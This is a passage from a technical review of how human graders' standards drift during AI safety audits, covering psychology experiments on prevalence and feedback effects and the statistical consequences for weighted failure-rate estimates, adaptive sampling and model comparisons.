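The weights did not change significantly between rounds. This doesn't contradict the EvalGen study, because here the researchers supplied the eight qualities and participants could not add others. A modest change in one of the weights could also have gone undetected, since the smallest p-value was 0.071 after correction for multiple tests.

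Despite the paper's title, the evidence for a severity shift is weak too. The average score of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01, which includes no change. The scores were clearly noisy, however. The correlation between the first and second scores was only 0.59, using a version that also counts shifts in level as disagreement. One person's score would have to move by about 4.4 points out of 10 to be confidently distinguished from noise.

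Between the rounds, Zhang, Wang and Chen tuned an automatic evaluator to the first-round scores and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second round. These ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set. To correct for drift, the researchers subtracted each participant's change on the repeated idea. This turned the gain into a loss of 0.16 points, and they concluded that the apparent improvement did not remain after the correction. But the interval for the corrected difference runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so a real gain of 0.29 is still possible.

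In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) report that people's criteria got worse over three rounds of judging answers from several language models. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues such as fluency, and accepted wrong answers that were well written. They also tended to merge criteria that the researchers had kept separate, such as correctness, relevance and bias. However, the researchers deliberately changed the tasks between rounds and moved from rating scales to checklists. Harder tasks or different forms could have produced the same result without any lasting change in the evaluators.

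### Revised rubrics and replaced graders

Auditors also change standards on purpose, by revising a rubric, retraining graders or hiring new ones. They know when they made the change, but they still have to find out how much it affected the grades.

Feedback may have little effect on how severely graders mark. In *“On the same page”?*, researchers gave general practice (family medicine) examiners feedback on their marking and found no evidence that it reduced differences in severity. Fewer examiners were extreme outliers afterwards, but the researchers were unsure what this meant. The examiners could not estimate their own severity accurately, and their estimates became less accurate after the feedback. An auditor therefore shouldn't rely on graders to report whether they have become stricter.

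When the grader is a language model, reversing the rubric may not change the grades. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of health questions with grading criteria. The researchers kept each conversation and response the same but used a language model to reverse the meaning of the criterion. A judge that followed the criterion should have reversed its verdict every time. Gemma did so in 16.8% of cases and LLaMA in 32.2%. The researchers checked the reversed criteria by hand, though some faulty ones may have remained. People might follow a reversed criterion much more closely, but the result shows why an auditor should check that a new rubric has changed the grades.

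*Who Drifted* changed an automatic judge either by giving it a stricter prompt or by replacing it with a smaller model that used the same prompt. The human equivalent of replacing the model is giving the old team's rubric to a new team of graders.

Replacing a team can change the failure rate even if no individual grader changes, just as giving more of the work to a stricter grader can. The auditor can check for this by having both teams grade some of the same outputs, but a small overlap won't reliably show a difference. If the old team fails 7% of outputs and the new team would fail 9%, they would fail about 14 and 18 of 200 shared outputs. Even if the new team failed the same 14 plus four more, four disagreements between equally strict teams would all go the same way one time in eight. With 300 shared outputs and six extra failures, the chance would be 1 in 32.

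When an auditor revises a rubric partway through grading, she may not have to regrade everything. Adding a criterion can change a grade from safe to unsafe but not the reverse, so she only needs to regrade the outputs that passed. In the running example with equal strata, graders who are halfway through the 400 outputs will have passed about 169 and failed about 31. If she drops a criterion, she only needs to regrade the 31 failures, and if graders recorded their reasons, she can skip any failures that also broke another criterion. Regrading only some of the outputs assumes that graders still apply the rest of the rubric as they did before.

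### How closely this evidence matches safety grading

None of these studies followed people who grade AI outputs for safety. Participants in three of them (EvalGen; Zhang, Wang and Chen; Oliveira and colleagues) judged AI-generated text, but mainly for quality or credibility. Oliveira and colleagues' study came closest to safety because its criteria included ethical problems and bias.

Breast screening resembles safety grading because both involve looking for rare problems among mostly normal cases, and a miss can be serious. Exam marking also resembles it, because markers apply a written rubric to matters of degree. But large exam programmes are better protected against drift than many audits. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* describes how they train, certify and monitor hundreds or even thousands of markers, and give them example answers to mark against. Even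 so, markers' characteristics often change from one round of testing to the next, according to research cited in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*. A red team that hires six graders for two weeks might have more drift because it lacks these controls, or less because the work ends sooner.

The CIFAR-10H result is probably the hardest to apply to safety grading. Its graders quickly labeled 200 photographs of things like cats and trucks in one session, while safety graders may spend weeks reading distressing material about suicide or weapons. The result does show that passing attention checks doesn't guarantee steady work, even on an easy task.

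### Is drift an error or a sign of learning?

Exam researchers generally treat drift as error. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* describes marks higher or lower than an answer deserves as errors of judgement that threaten the validity of the scores. Two equally good essays should get the same mark, no matter who reads them or when. Likewise, two equally safe models should get the same grade even if an auditor tests them in different weeks.

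A fixed standard also makes it harder to relax the criteria without anyone noticing. The two EvalGen participants who relaxed their rule about proper nouns did so after seeing how often the model broke it. That may be sensible for a developer deciding what is good enough, but in a safety audit it could lead graders to stop counting a failure because it is common.

A change in graders' standards can reflect learning, because no rubric's author can foresee every harm. Suppose a rubric on self-harm fails replies that describe methods or encourage the user. After 50 conversations, a grader notices that the model sometimes promises to help the user hide a plan from their family. The rubric doesn't cover this, so under a fixed standard these replies count as safe. Grading more replies under that standard would make the estimated failure rate more precise, but the estimate would still leave out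 this harm. Shankar and colleagues argue that people can't fully determine their criteria before they have judged any outputs. Zhang, Wang and Chen describe human ratings as a moving target and recommend that developers track the changes.

The two sides often have different changes in mind. Neither side would call it learning when a tired grader misses a dangerous dose. They disagree mainly about changes in severity and criteria, where there may be no agreed answer to check against. Even then, an auditor can ask whether the grader can state her new rule, whether she would apply it to the outputs she graded earlier, and whether other graders accept her reasons. If she fails more replies on Friday but can't say why, the auditor has little reason to adopt her new standard. The case for revising the rubric is much stronger if she can point to the promise of secrecy and her colleagues agree that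 it is dangerous. They may not agree, just as participants disagreed about "#Nike".

Graders can also apply the original rubric throughout an audit and separately mark any output that seems harmful for a reason the rubric leaves out. The auditor could then report, say, a failure rate of 6.8% under the original rubric and 8.1% if promises of secrecy also count as failures. The second figure would be valid only if graders had looked for such promises from the start or had rechecked the earlier outputs for them.

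This depends on graders being able to apply a rule they no longer fully agree with. The EvalGen participant who stuck to earlier grades did so at least twice. But Oliveira and colleagues' evaluators had trouble distinguishing even the criteria on their forms, so some graders may let the new concern affect both answers.

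## How the mix of outputs shown to graders changes their standards

Graders' standards would drift somewhat under any selection rule, but the rule can also cause drift, because people judge each case partly against the cases they have just seen. The rule controls the order in which a grader sees outputs and the queue prevalence, which is the share of those outputs that are harmful.

In the running example, queue prevalence is about 6.8% in a simple random sample, 15.5% with equal strata and 50% when a red team searches only the riskier half of the borderline outputs.

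In experiments, when the cases people are looking for become rare, people sometimes start to count milder cases and sometimes miss more of the real ones. Which effect occurs seems to depend largely on whether people find out after each judgement if they were right.

### When people expand a category that has become rare

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue, each for half a second, and asked whether each dot was blue. About half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. This share then stayed the same for one group, while for the other it fell in steps to 6% by the 351st dot and remained there.

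The group with the unchanged mix judged each colour the same way at the end as at the start. The other group called more of the in-between dots blue in the last 200 trials than in the first 200. Levari and colleagues named this prevalence-induced concept change. They then varied the experiment to see whether the effect would go away.

| Change to the experiment | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
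| Students knew that blue dots would become rarer | 39 | They still called more dots blue |
| Some students had instructions to stay consistent, and some of those could also earn a bonus | 91 | They still called more dots blue |
| For some students, blue dots fell from 50% to 6% at once | 37 | The effect was about the same as with a gradual fall |
| Blue dots rose from 6% to 50% | 22 | Students called fewer in-between dots blue |

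The bonus was $10 for each of the five most consistent students. The researchers' statistical model estimated that the effect was about 30% smaller with both the instruction to be consistent and the bonus than with neither, and 27% larger with the instruction alone. The groups were small, so the increase may not be reliable, but there is no sign that the instruction alone helped.

The effect also appeared in judgements unrelated to colour. In one experiment, 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening. When threatening faces became rare, students called more of the neutral ones threatening. In another, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. For half of the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. These students rejected more of the ambiguous proposals in the last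 48 trials than in the first 48. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would actually cause itching.

The ethics experiment resembles safety grading more closely than the others do, because the students read text with no time limit and made a moral judgement. But the proposals averaged only 25 words, while a safety grader may read long conversations and usually has a rubric to follow.

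Range-frequency theory may explain the effect. According to the theory, people judge an item by where it falls between the lowest and highest values they have seen, and by how many of the other items it exceeds. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) describes the theory as an influential account of the effect.

Suppose harm runs from 0 to 1, outputs at 0.5 or above are unsafe, and the safe outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. An output with a harm of 0.45 should pass. It is worse than 90% of the safe outputs, so the share of the whole queue that it exceeds is

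0.9 × (1 − queue prevalence)

This output is worse than 45% of the queue when prevalence is 50%, and worse than 85% when prevalence is 6%. A grader who relied on rank alone would think the same text had gone from average to one of the worst. Its place in the range would stay at 0.45 as long as she still saw an occasional extreme failure. Albrecht and Spektor cite a 2022 experiment in which Levari made the rare category more extreme, so that ambiguous items kept the same relative position. This reduced or eliminated the effect.

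### When people miss rare targets

Earlier research had found the opposite. For example, when weapons are rare, people searching X-rays of luggage miss a larger share of them and usually raise fewer false alarms. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

To measure it, researchers separate how well people can tell targets from other items and how much evidence they need before they report a target. Let H be the share of unsafe outputs that a grader fails, F the share of safe outputs that she fails, and z the function that converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Then

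sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Psychologists call the threshold the "criterion", but a change in it corresponds to a severity shift, not to a criteria change. A grader who fails 80% of unsafe outputs and 20% of safe ones has a sensitivity of 1.68 and a threshold of 0. If she later fails only 60% of unsafe outputs and 7.6% of safe ones, she has become more lenient, with a threshold of 0.59, but her sensitivity is the same, meaning she can still tell safe and unsafe outputs apart equally well.

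*How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) notes that people also tend to give up a visual search sooner when targets are rare. If graders do the same, that would be a change in their reliability.

Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, tested how the share of fakes affects identity checks. Across three online experiments, more than 2,200 people compared a face on an identity document with a photo or video of the person presenting it. Each person made 100 checks, of which 10%, 50% or 90% involved a fake. People accepted a larger share of the fakes when fakes were rare, and rejected a larger share of the genuine documents when genuine ones were rare.

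Police officers, security guards, bar staff and others who checked documents for a living were no better than the general public at avoiding these errors. Telling people after each check whether they had been right didn't help either, and shifted their answers further towards whichever answer was more common. In the second and third experiments, making some participants look at the faces again and consider the similarities or differences didn't reliably reduce the errors.

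### What feedback does

The mix of errors helps explain why feedback makes people more lenient. The grader in this example fails 80% of unsafe outputs and 20% of safe ones. If 50 of the 100 outputs in her queue are unsafe, she misses 10 unsafe outputs and wrongly fails 10 safe ones. If only 6 are unsafe, she misses about one and wrongly fails about 19. If someone then points out each mistake, almost all the feedback will be about safe outputs she should have passed, so she is likely to start failing fewer outputs.

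Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) give a similar explanation in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*. They also point out that without feedback, people can infer the prevalence only from their own answers. A grader who has passed nearly every output may conclude that failures are rare, or that she has been too lenient.

In 2021, Lyu, Levari, Wolfe and others tested people with and without feedback, using the same range of stimuli. According to Wolfe, people reliably reported fewer rare targets when they received feedback after each trial. Without feedback, they tended to expand the category of targets, but less reliably.

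Two later studies used medical images. In Wolfe's study, 803 users of a phone app judged whether pictures of skin lesions showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Either 50% or 20% of the pictures in each set of 80 showed melanoma. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, 25 novices and 21 medical professionals looked for blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. The share of blast cells began at 50% and fell to 20%. Participants were not told these percentages in either study.

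With feedback, people in both studies raised their thresholds when targets were rarer, so they reported fewer of them. Without feedback, their thresholds hardly changed:

| Group, judging without feedback | Threshold at 50% prevalence | Threshold at 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| App users, skin lesions | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Novices, blood cells, before any feedback trials | 0.04 | −0.09 |
| Novices, blood cells, after feedback trials | 0.89 | 0.91 |
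| Professionals, blood cells, before feedback trials | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Professionals, blood cells, after feedback trials | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Four of the five changes go in the direction Levari and colleagues found, but none is statistically significant. The blood-cell groups had only 9 to 13 people each, so the comparisons could have missed a modest effect. Wolfe's much larger study suggests that any effect on these lesion judgements was small.

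The effects of feedback lasted beyond the trials that included it. Novices who started with feedback still had a threshold of 0.89 when the feedback stopped and the prevalence returned to 50%, compared with 0.04 for those who hadn't yet had any feedback. In Wolfe's study, after a set with feedback, people reported fewer melanomas if that set had contained few and more if it had contained many. The time between sets, which could be more than a day, made no significant difference. Sets without feedback had little or no effect on the next one.

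Feedback shifted the professionals' thresholds less than the novices'. The professionals' thresholds were also higher before any feedback, which Lyu and colleagues suggest may come from working where disease is rare. Safety graders could likewise bring habits from earlier jobs.

Auditors rarely know the right grade for every output in the real queue, but they may train graders on a practice set with known answers. If half of that set is unsafe and trainees see the answer after each grade, Wolfe's findings suggest that they will begin the real work by failing outputs readily. One-sided feedback could also change their thresholds. Wolfe observes that airport staff learn about some false alarms by opening suspicious bags, but probably hear nothing about the weapons they miss. Similarly, if a developer challenges only the "unsafe" grades in an audit, graders will hear about the safe outputs they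 failed but not about the unsafe ones they passed, which would probably make them more lenient.

Knowing how common targets are may have a similar effect to feedback. Lyu and colleagues cite research in which people who knew that targets were rare became more reluctant to report them, even without feedback. But the students who knew that blue dots would become rarer called more dots blue. Those students didn't know how rare the dots would become, and blue and purple have no agreed boundary. No experiment has shown whether either difference explains the conflicting results.

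### How general the expansion effect is

Albrecht and Spektor question whether prevalence-induced concept change is a basic feature of human judgement. They point to studies by Devine and colleagues in which the effect appeared in judgements of women's body size but not of men's, and suggest that social expectations may determine when it occurs. But according to the title of Devine and colleagues' 2024 paper, the prevalence of muscular bodies, though not of thin ones, biased young men's judgements. So the effect may depend on which feature becomes rare as well as on whose bodies people are judging.

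Albrecht and Spektor also ran a computer simulation in which they trained a small neural network with a short memory to sort numbers into high and low, then tested it on a sequence with few high numbers. It correctly classified almost all the low numbers but only 61% of the high ones, so it favoured the common category. This is weak evidence about people, and they acknowledge that they collected no new human data. The network had also learned from correct labels, which are a form of feedback, and people who receive feedback make the same kind of error.

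The review by Lyu and colleagues suggests that, without feedback or knowledge of the prevalence, people expand a rare category fairly consistently when it has no clear boundary, as with colours, but that results vary when the right answer is clearer. Of three studies in which people judged whether two photos showed the same face, one found that people reported more of the rare cases, another found a small effect in the same direction, and the third found no significant change.

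Safety rubrics contain questions of degree, such as whether an output is "too detailed", as well as questions of fact. Graders are probably more likely to expand the categories that depend on degree.

### Order and contrast

The order of outputs can affect grades even when queue prevalence stays the same. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, asked 240 online workers to rate the sizes of five circles. The workers saw one circle at a time and said where it ranked among all five, from the lowest 10% to the highest 10%. Two workers saw each of the 120 possible orders.

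On average, the workers scored the two smallest circles higher when these circles came early than when they came late. They scored the largest circle slightly lower when it came early. Wang and Pananjady suggest that the workers avoided extreme scores at first because they expected more extreme circles to follow.

Their mathematical model of this behaviour gives the circle in position t an average score of

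r / (t + 1)

where r is its rank among the circles seen so far, counting from the smallest. The first circle always scores 1/2, because there is nothing to compare it with. Now suppose the smallest circle comes first, followed by the third, fourth and fifth smallest, and then the second smallest. The last circle scores 2/6, less than the first one, although it is larger.

Wang and Pananjady tested this order on 50 more workers. Half remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of those 25 still didn't give it the higher score. If graders score harm in the same way, their scores may rank two outputs in the wrong order even when the graders remember which was worse.

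Another experiment with ten circles measured the effect of contrast. One group saw the five smallest circles and then the five largest, while the other saw the five largest twice. On a scale from 1 to 10, the first group rated the large circles 8.99 on average, and the second group rated them 6.78 on their second appearance.

These workers had to compare each circle with the rest of the pool, so their scores naturally depended on the other circles. Safety graders are supposed to apply a fixed rule, which should weaken the effect. The effect may be stronger if they score harm from 1 to 5 without examples of what each score means. Wang and Pananjady also expect order to matter less when people grade many items from a slowly changing pool, because the graders gradually learn what the pool contains.

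There is some evidence of contrast in judgements of text. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) reports that an annotator rating texts for subjectivity felt that several subjective texts in a row had made later ones seem more objective, though this is only one person's impression.

Studies of hate speech provide larger samples. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) asked 917 people to label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts, which presented the two questions together or separately and in different orders. The share of hate-speech labels ranged from 26.8% to 33.5% across the layouts, although every layout used the same tweets. This shows that the arrangement of questions affects the labels people choose, but it doesn't test the effect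 of the mix of tweets.

Each person labelled up to 50 tweets. In all five layouts, people were less likely to apply either label to tweets that came later in a batch, according to an abstract from the 2024 *Conference on Foundations and Advances of Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, hosted by Germany's statistical office, Destatis. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, by Beck, Eckman and colleagues, also found that people's judgements changed with the order of the items.

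Either tiredness or contrast could explain the decline. People labelled more than half of the tweets offensive, probably a much higher share than most of them see in everyday reading, so mildly offensive tweets may have seemed more acceptable as people got used to the material. An experiment would have to vary the share of offensive tweets to distinguish the two explanations.

### Predictions for three kinds of queue

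The predictions below are inferences from these experiments, not results from people grading AI outputs for safety.

| Queue | Without feedback | With feedback after every grade |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched with likely failures | Graders pass more borderline outputs | Graders fail more borderline outputs |
| Failures thin out during a search | Graders begin to fail milder outputs | Graders miss more of the remaining failures |
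| Model becomes safer between rounds | The improvement looks too small | The improvement looks too large |

The predictions for grading without feedback are more relevant to most audits, because feedback requires someone to know the right answer. Weatherford and colleagues point out that if someone already knew the right answer in an identity check, a human check would be unnecessary.

**Enriched queues.** If the mix stays constant, graders will probably adjust their standards early and then keep them steady, as the students did when half the dots were blue throughout. An auditor who compared the first week's grades with the last week's might find no drift, even though the graders were more lenient than they would have been with a random sample. More enriched queues should have a larger effect. Under the range-frequency formula, the output with a harm of 0.45 is worse than 84% of a random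 sample, 76% of a sample with equal strata and 45% of a queue from the riskier half of the borderline outputs. The moderate enrichment used to estimate failure rates should therefore change standards much less than a red-team search does.

Failures can become rarer in the grading queue as a red team's search progresses. Suppose the team finishes the riskier half of the borderline outputs and moves on to the other half, and the share of failures in the queue falls from 50% to 10%. This is nearly as large a drop as in the dot experiments. If graders start failing just 5% of the outputs they would have passed before, they will fail 14.5% of the new queue instead of 10%. Nearly a third of the outputs they fail will then be due to the change in their standard.

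An adaptive search could make this worse by selecting more of the mild outputs that graders had begun to fail. A team that planned to stop when failures became rare could continue too long. If graders received feedback, the same team might stop too early because graders were missing the failures that remained. Graders' standards could change within a single audit. In the ethics experiment, the share of unethical proposals was at its lowest for only the last 72 trials, and students' judgements had already changed by then.

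**Safer models.** Levari and colleagues warn that people who reduce a problem may not notice their progress, because they judge each new case against a background they have improved. This effect may be small for a model that was already fairly safe. If the failure rate in a random sample falls from 6.8% to 3.4%, the output with a harm of 0.45 goes from being worse than 84% of the sample to being worse than 87%. But if developers halve the failures in a red-team queue, from 50% to 25%, the same output goes from being worse than 45% of the queue to being worse than 68%.

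The effect could be larger if developers fix the worst failures first. If the most harmful output left in the queue has a harm of 0.6, the same borderline output is three-quarters of the way up the range instead of less than half. Graders might then fail it for the first time, even though the model's borderline replies are no worse than before. Retraining the graders between rounds could make the improvement look even smaller, because graders who practise on the old model's failures and see the right answers may start the second round more ready to fail outputs.

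## What changing standards do to estimates and rankings from selected grades

Weighting corrects for unequal selection and human grades correct for a bad automatic judge, but neither corrects for graders who change their standards partway through an audit. How this drift affects the result depends largely on when graders see each kind of output.

### The fixed-standard assumption

In their November 2026 method, Gao and colleagues formally state the usual assumption that each output X has a human label Y drawn from an "unknown, fixed conditional distribution". The label can be partly random, so two graders may disagree about the same output, but the chance that it is labeled "unsafe" can't change from day to day. Their guarantee requires this assumption but none about the accuracy of the automatic judges. They leave shifts over time and inconsistent annotators to future work.

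*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, from the same month, assumes that prompts and preferences come from one distribution throughout and that the chance of selecting each pair settles as results accumulate. If preferences keep changing, those chances may never settle under a selection rule that follows the current scores. This paper, too, leaves shifting preferences to future work.

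Other methods build the assumption into their notation. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) chooses items to label from a finite pool, gives each item a single response, and removes it from the pool once someone has labelled it. Liu, Zou and colleagues define the true answer as the average of one stored outcome per item.

The tests of these methods couldn't have revealed a problem with drift. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that voters on Chatbot Arena became pickier over time, but Gao and colleagues drew votes from the site at random, which mixed early and late votes evenly. In the ranking paper's main simulation, the preferences came from a reward model whose scores never change. Liu, Zou and colleagues used stored labels, so an item got the same label no matter when a method selected it.

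Without the assumption, the mathematics changes in one place. Gao and colleagues' proof relies on the weighted score (R/π)(Y − μ), where μ is a candidate failure rate. When the standard is fixed, this score averages zero at every step if μ is the true rate. When the standard changes, its average at step t is

μₜ − μ

where μₜ is the failure rate under the standard that graders hold at that step. No single value of μ then makes the average zero throughout the audit.

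### Why the outputs most worth grading are sensitive to drift

Suppose an output has a harm score s and a grader has a threshold τ. A simple model of the chance that she marks the output unsafe is

p = σ(s − τ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. If the threshold falls by a small amount δ, the chance of an "unsafe" grade rises by about

p(1 − p) × δ

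because p(1 − p) is the slope of the curve. It is also the variance of a yes-or-no grade, which Neyman allocation uses to decide where extra grades are most useful. In this model, then, the outputs most worth grading are also the ones whose grades change most when the threshold moves. If the threshold falls by 0.1, a 30% chance rises by about 2.1 percentage points and a 1% chance by only about 0.1.

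Suppose that, halfway through the audit in the running example, the unsafe rate rises from 1% to 2% among clear outputs and from 30% to 50% among borderline ones. The failure rate for the whole pool then rises from 6.8% to 11.6%. Borderline outputs make up only a fifth of the pool, but they account for 4.0 of the 4.8 points. A single drop in the threshold could cause almost the same changes in the two unsafe rates. If all the outputs in a stratum had the same harm score, a drop of 0.77 would raise the rates to 2.1% and 48%.

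Drift looks larger in the raw grades of a selective sample. When the sample includes the same number of outputs from each stratum, the unweighted share of unsafe grades rises 10.5 points, from 15.5% to 26%. The weighted share rises 4.8 points, the same as in a simple random sample. Unequal selection therefore doesn't by itself make a weighted estimate more sensitive to drift.

High variance doesn't always mean high sensitivity, because grades can be hard to predict for different reasons. In a group of 2,000 outputs, every one might be a close call that graders would fail 30% of the time. Or 600 might be plainly dangerous and 1,400 plainly harmless, but the automatic judge can't tell them apart. The variance is 0.21 in both cases, so Neyman allocation treats them the same. A slightly lower threshold would change many grades in the first case and hardly any in the second.

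Random errors have their largest effect on a different part of the pool. If tired graders give the wrong grade 5% of the time, the chance of an "unsafe" grade changes by

0.05 × (1 − 2p)

which is greatest for outputs that are almost always safe. The unsafe rate then rises from 1% to 5.9% among clear outputs, but only from 30% to 32% among borderline ones. The estimated failure rate would rise to 11.1%, nearly as much as in the severity shift, although the graders' threshold hasn't moved.

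### Random order recovers the average standard

Suppose the outputs come up for selection in random order, and the auditor decides whether to send each one to a grader as it comes up. Averaged over the possible orders, the output at step t is a typical member of the pool. Its weighted grade (R/π)Y therefore averages μₜ, because R/π averages 1 whatever the selection probability. The expected estimate after n steps is

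(μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μₙ) / n

which is the average failure rate over the audit. In the example, this is halfway between 6.8% and 11.6%, or 9.2%.

This still holds if the selection probabilities change during the audit. Suppose the auditor uses simple random sampling and doubles the selection probability in the second half. She collects twice as many grades there, but each has half the weight, so the two halves still count equally. If she pooled the grades without weights, the later standard would count for two-thirds of the result, and the expected estimate would be 10.0%.

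For a similar reason, *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) estimates a deployed model's current error rate by requesting labels for a uniform random sample of recent cases. The paper calls uniform sampling the key condition for a valid guarantee with few assumptions about drift.

Weighting gives the average of the standards that graders held, but selection may have influenced those standards. If a queue full of dangerous outputs makes graders more lenient about borderline ones, μₜ falls. Weighting can't reverse this effect, because the selection probabilities don't account for how the rest of the queue affected a grader's judgement.

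The average may also be the wrong target, because it differs from both the first and the last standard by 2.4 points no matter how many grades the auditor collects.

Early stopping also affects the estimate, because the stopping time determines which standards enter the average. Suppose a company only needs to know whether the failure rate is below 10%. If the early evidence is strong enough, the auditor can stop while graders still hold the standard that gives 6.8%, even though the later standard would have given 11.6%. A confidence sequence doesn't solve this problem, because its guarantee is about a single true rate, and here the rate changes.

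### When strata reach graders at different times

An adaptive design often changes the mix of outputs during the audit. Suppose the auditor starts with proportional sampling, collects 160 grades on clear outputs and 40 on borderline ones in the first half, and then spends the other 200 on borderline outputs. She might well do this, because in about 20% of audits the first 160 clear outputs include none graded unsafe, and Neyman allocation would then give the clear stratum no more grades.

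The clear outputs have only early grades, so their expected unsafe rate is 1%. The borderline outputs have 40 early grades and 200 late ones, so theirs is

(40 × 30% + 200 × 50%) / 240 = 46.7%

The expected estimate for the whole pool is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 46.7%, or 10.1%. This estimate mixes standards and does not equal the first failure rate, the last, or their average.

The bias relative to the average standard is the sum, over the strata, of

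stratum's share of the pool × (share of its grades that are late − 0.5) × change in its unsafe rate

For clear outputs, this is 0.8 × (0 − 0.5) × 1, or −0.4 points. For borderline outputs, it is 0.2 × (0.833 − 0.5) × 20, or 1.33 points. The total is 0.93 points. The bias would be zero if each stratum received half of its grades in each half of the audit.

Finding a few unsafe outputs among the clear ones wouldn't help much. If the auditor estimated the first-half rates correctly and followed Neyman allocation for the full 400 grades, she would select 26 clear and 174 borderline outputs for the second half. The expected estimate would be 10.2%.

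The next table compares this plan with two that keep the mix constant. The last three columns show the typical error (root mean squared error) against each possible target standard.

| Plan | Expected estimate | Standard error (points) | Error against first standard (6.8%) | Error against average (9.2%) | Error against last standard (11.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional strata in both halves | 9.2% | 1.20 | 2.68 | 1.20 | 2.68 |
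| Equal strata in both halves | 9.2% | 0.97 | 2.59 | 0.97 | 2.59 |
| Proportional strata, then only borderline | 10.1% | 0.90 | 3.45 | 1.29 | 1.72 |

The plan that changes the mix has the smallest standard error but is the least accurate against the average standard. Liu, Zou and colleagues define mean squared error as the variance plus the squared bias. For this plan, that is 0.80 × 10⁻⁴ plus 0.87 × 10⁻⁴, or 1.67 × 10⁻⁴. Proportional sampling has a higher variance but no bias, so its mean squared error equals its variance, 1.45 × 10⁻⁴.

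If the auditor wants to estimate results under the last standard, changing the mix gives the smallest error of the three plans because most of the borderline grades are recent. The estimate is still about 1.5 points too low on average. Measured against the first standard, the same plan has by far the largest error.

The equal-strata plan favours borderline outputs throughout the audit but has a small standard error and no bias relative to the average standard, so the bias doesn't come from favouring them.

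An auditor can't detect this bias from the usual confidence interval, which reflects only the variation between samples. When the mix changes, a 95% interval contains the average failure rate in only about 82% of audits. With a larger pool and four times as many grades, the interval would be half as wide but still centred on the same wrong value, so it would contain the average rate in only about 45% of audits. The mean squared error would then be about three times that of proportional sampling.

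The adaptive plan also prevents the auditor from collecting the data needed to correct it. Under the last standard, Neyman allocation would split 400 grades into about 211 clear and 189 borderline, compared with 186 and 214 under the first. The clear stratum should get more grades because their standard deviation has risen from 0.10 to 0.14. But the auditor has stopped grading clear outputs, so she has no evidence of the rise. Because these outputs have zero probability of selection in the second half, no weighting can recover their unsafe rate under the later standard. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* describes a similar problem in systems that pass difficult cases to an expert. A system that rarely consults the expert can't detect that the expert's accuracy has recovered.

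The same schedule can help when graders get tired. Suppose the threshold stays fixed, but graders make random errors on 5% of outputs in the second half. The right answer is still 6.8%. Proportional sampling throughout would give 9.0% on average. Switching to borderline outputs would give 7.1%, because graders would finish the clear outputs, where random errors distort the estimate most, before they tire.

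### Comparing the failure rates of two models

Drift can make two identical models appear to differ. Suppose graders read 400 of one model's outputs in the first half of an audit and 400 of the other's in the second half, with each set sampled proportionally from the strata. The expected failure rates are 6.8% and 11.6%, a difference of 4.8 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points, so an ordinary test would find a statistically significant difference in about 80% of such audits.

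If graders read both models' outputs in the same proportions throughout, both expected estimates are 9.2% and the false difference disappears. But when the models really differ, a change in standards can still change their ranking. Suppose model A is the model in the running example and 800 of model B's 10,000 outputs are so dangerous that graders always fail them, while the other 9,200 are clear.

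| Standard | Model A's failure rate | Model B's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.8% | 8.9% |
| Average | 9.2% | 9.4% |
| Last | 11.6% | 9.8% |

The ranking depends on the target standard, since model A is safer under the first standard and model B is safer under the last. Lowering the threshold for an unsafe grade raises model A's failure rate more because many of its outputs were just below the old threshold. Under the average standard, the two models look almost equal even though they fail differently.

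### Comparisons between pairs

When graders compare two outputs directly, a uniform change in severity has no effect. If they judge how far each output's harm exceeds the threshold, the chance that they call output i worse than output j is

σ((sᵢ − τ) − (sⱼ − τ)) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

The threshold τ cancels out. Graders who compared replies from the two identical models would favour neither model in either half of the audit.

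The threshold cancels only if it changes equally for both outputs. Suppose graders initially consider two replies equally bad, one with excessive detail and one with named drug doses, and then become stricter only about detail. If the threshold for detail falls by 0.8, they will choose the overly detailed reply as the worse one 69% of the time. An option such as "both are acceptable" also makes the comparison depend on the threshold, because graders have to decide whether each reply is good enough.

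Noisier grading usually preserves the order of outputs but makes the differences between them look smaller. If the noise in graders' judgements doubles, two outputs that are 2 points apart will look 1 point apart, and graders will identify the more harmful one in 73% of comparisons instead of 88%. A pair that graders compare late, when they are tired, will therefore look closer than an equally different pair they compared early.

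A change in how graders weight their criteria can reverse a ranking. Suppose graders judge replies about self-harm by how much practical detail they give and how strongly they encourage the user. At first, graders give detail a weight of 0.7 and encouragement a weight of 0.3. Later, they become more concerned about encouragement and change the weights to 0.4 for detail and 0.6 for encouragement.

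| Reply | Detail | Encouragement | Early harm score | Late harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
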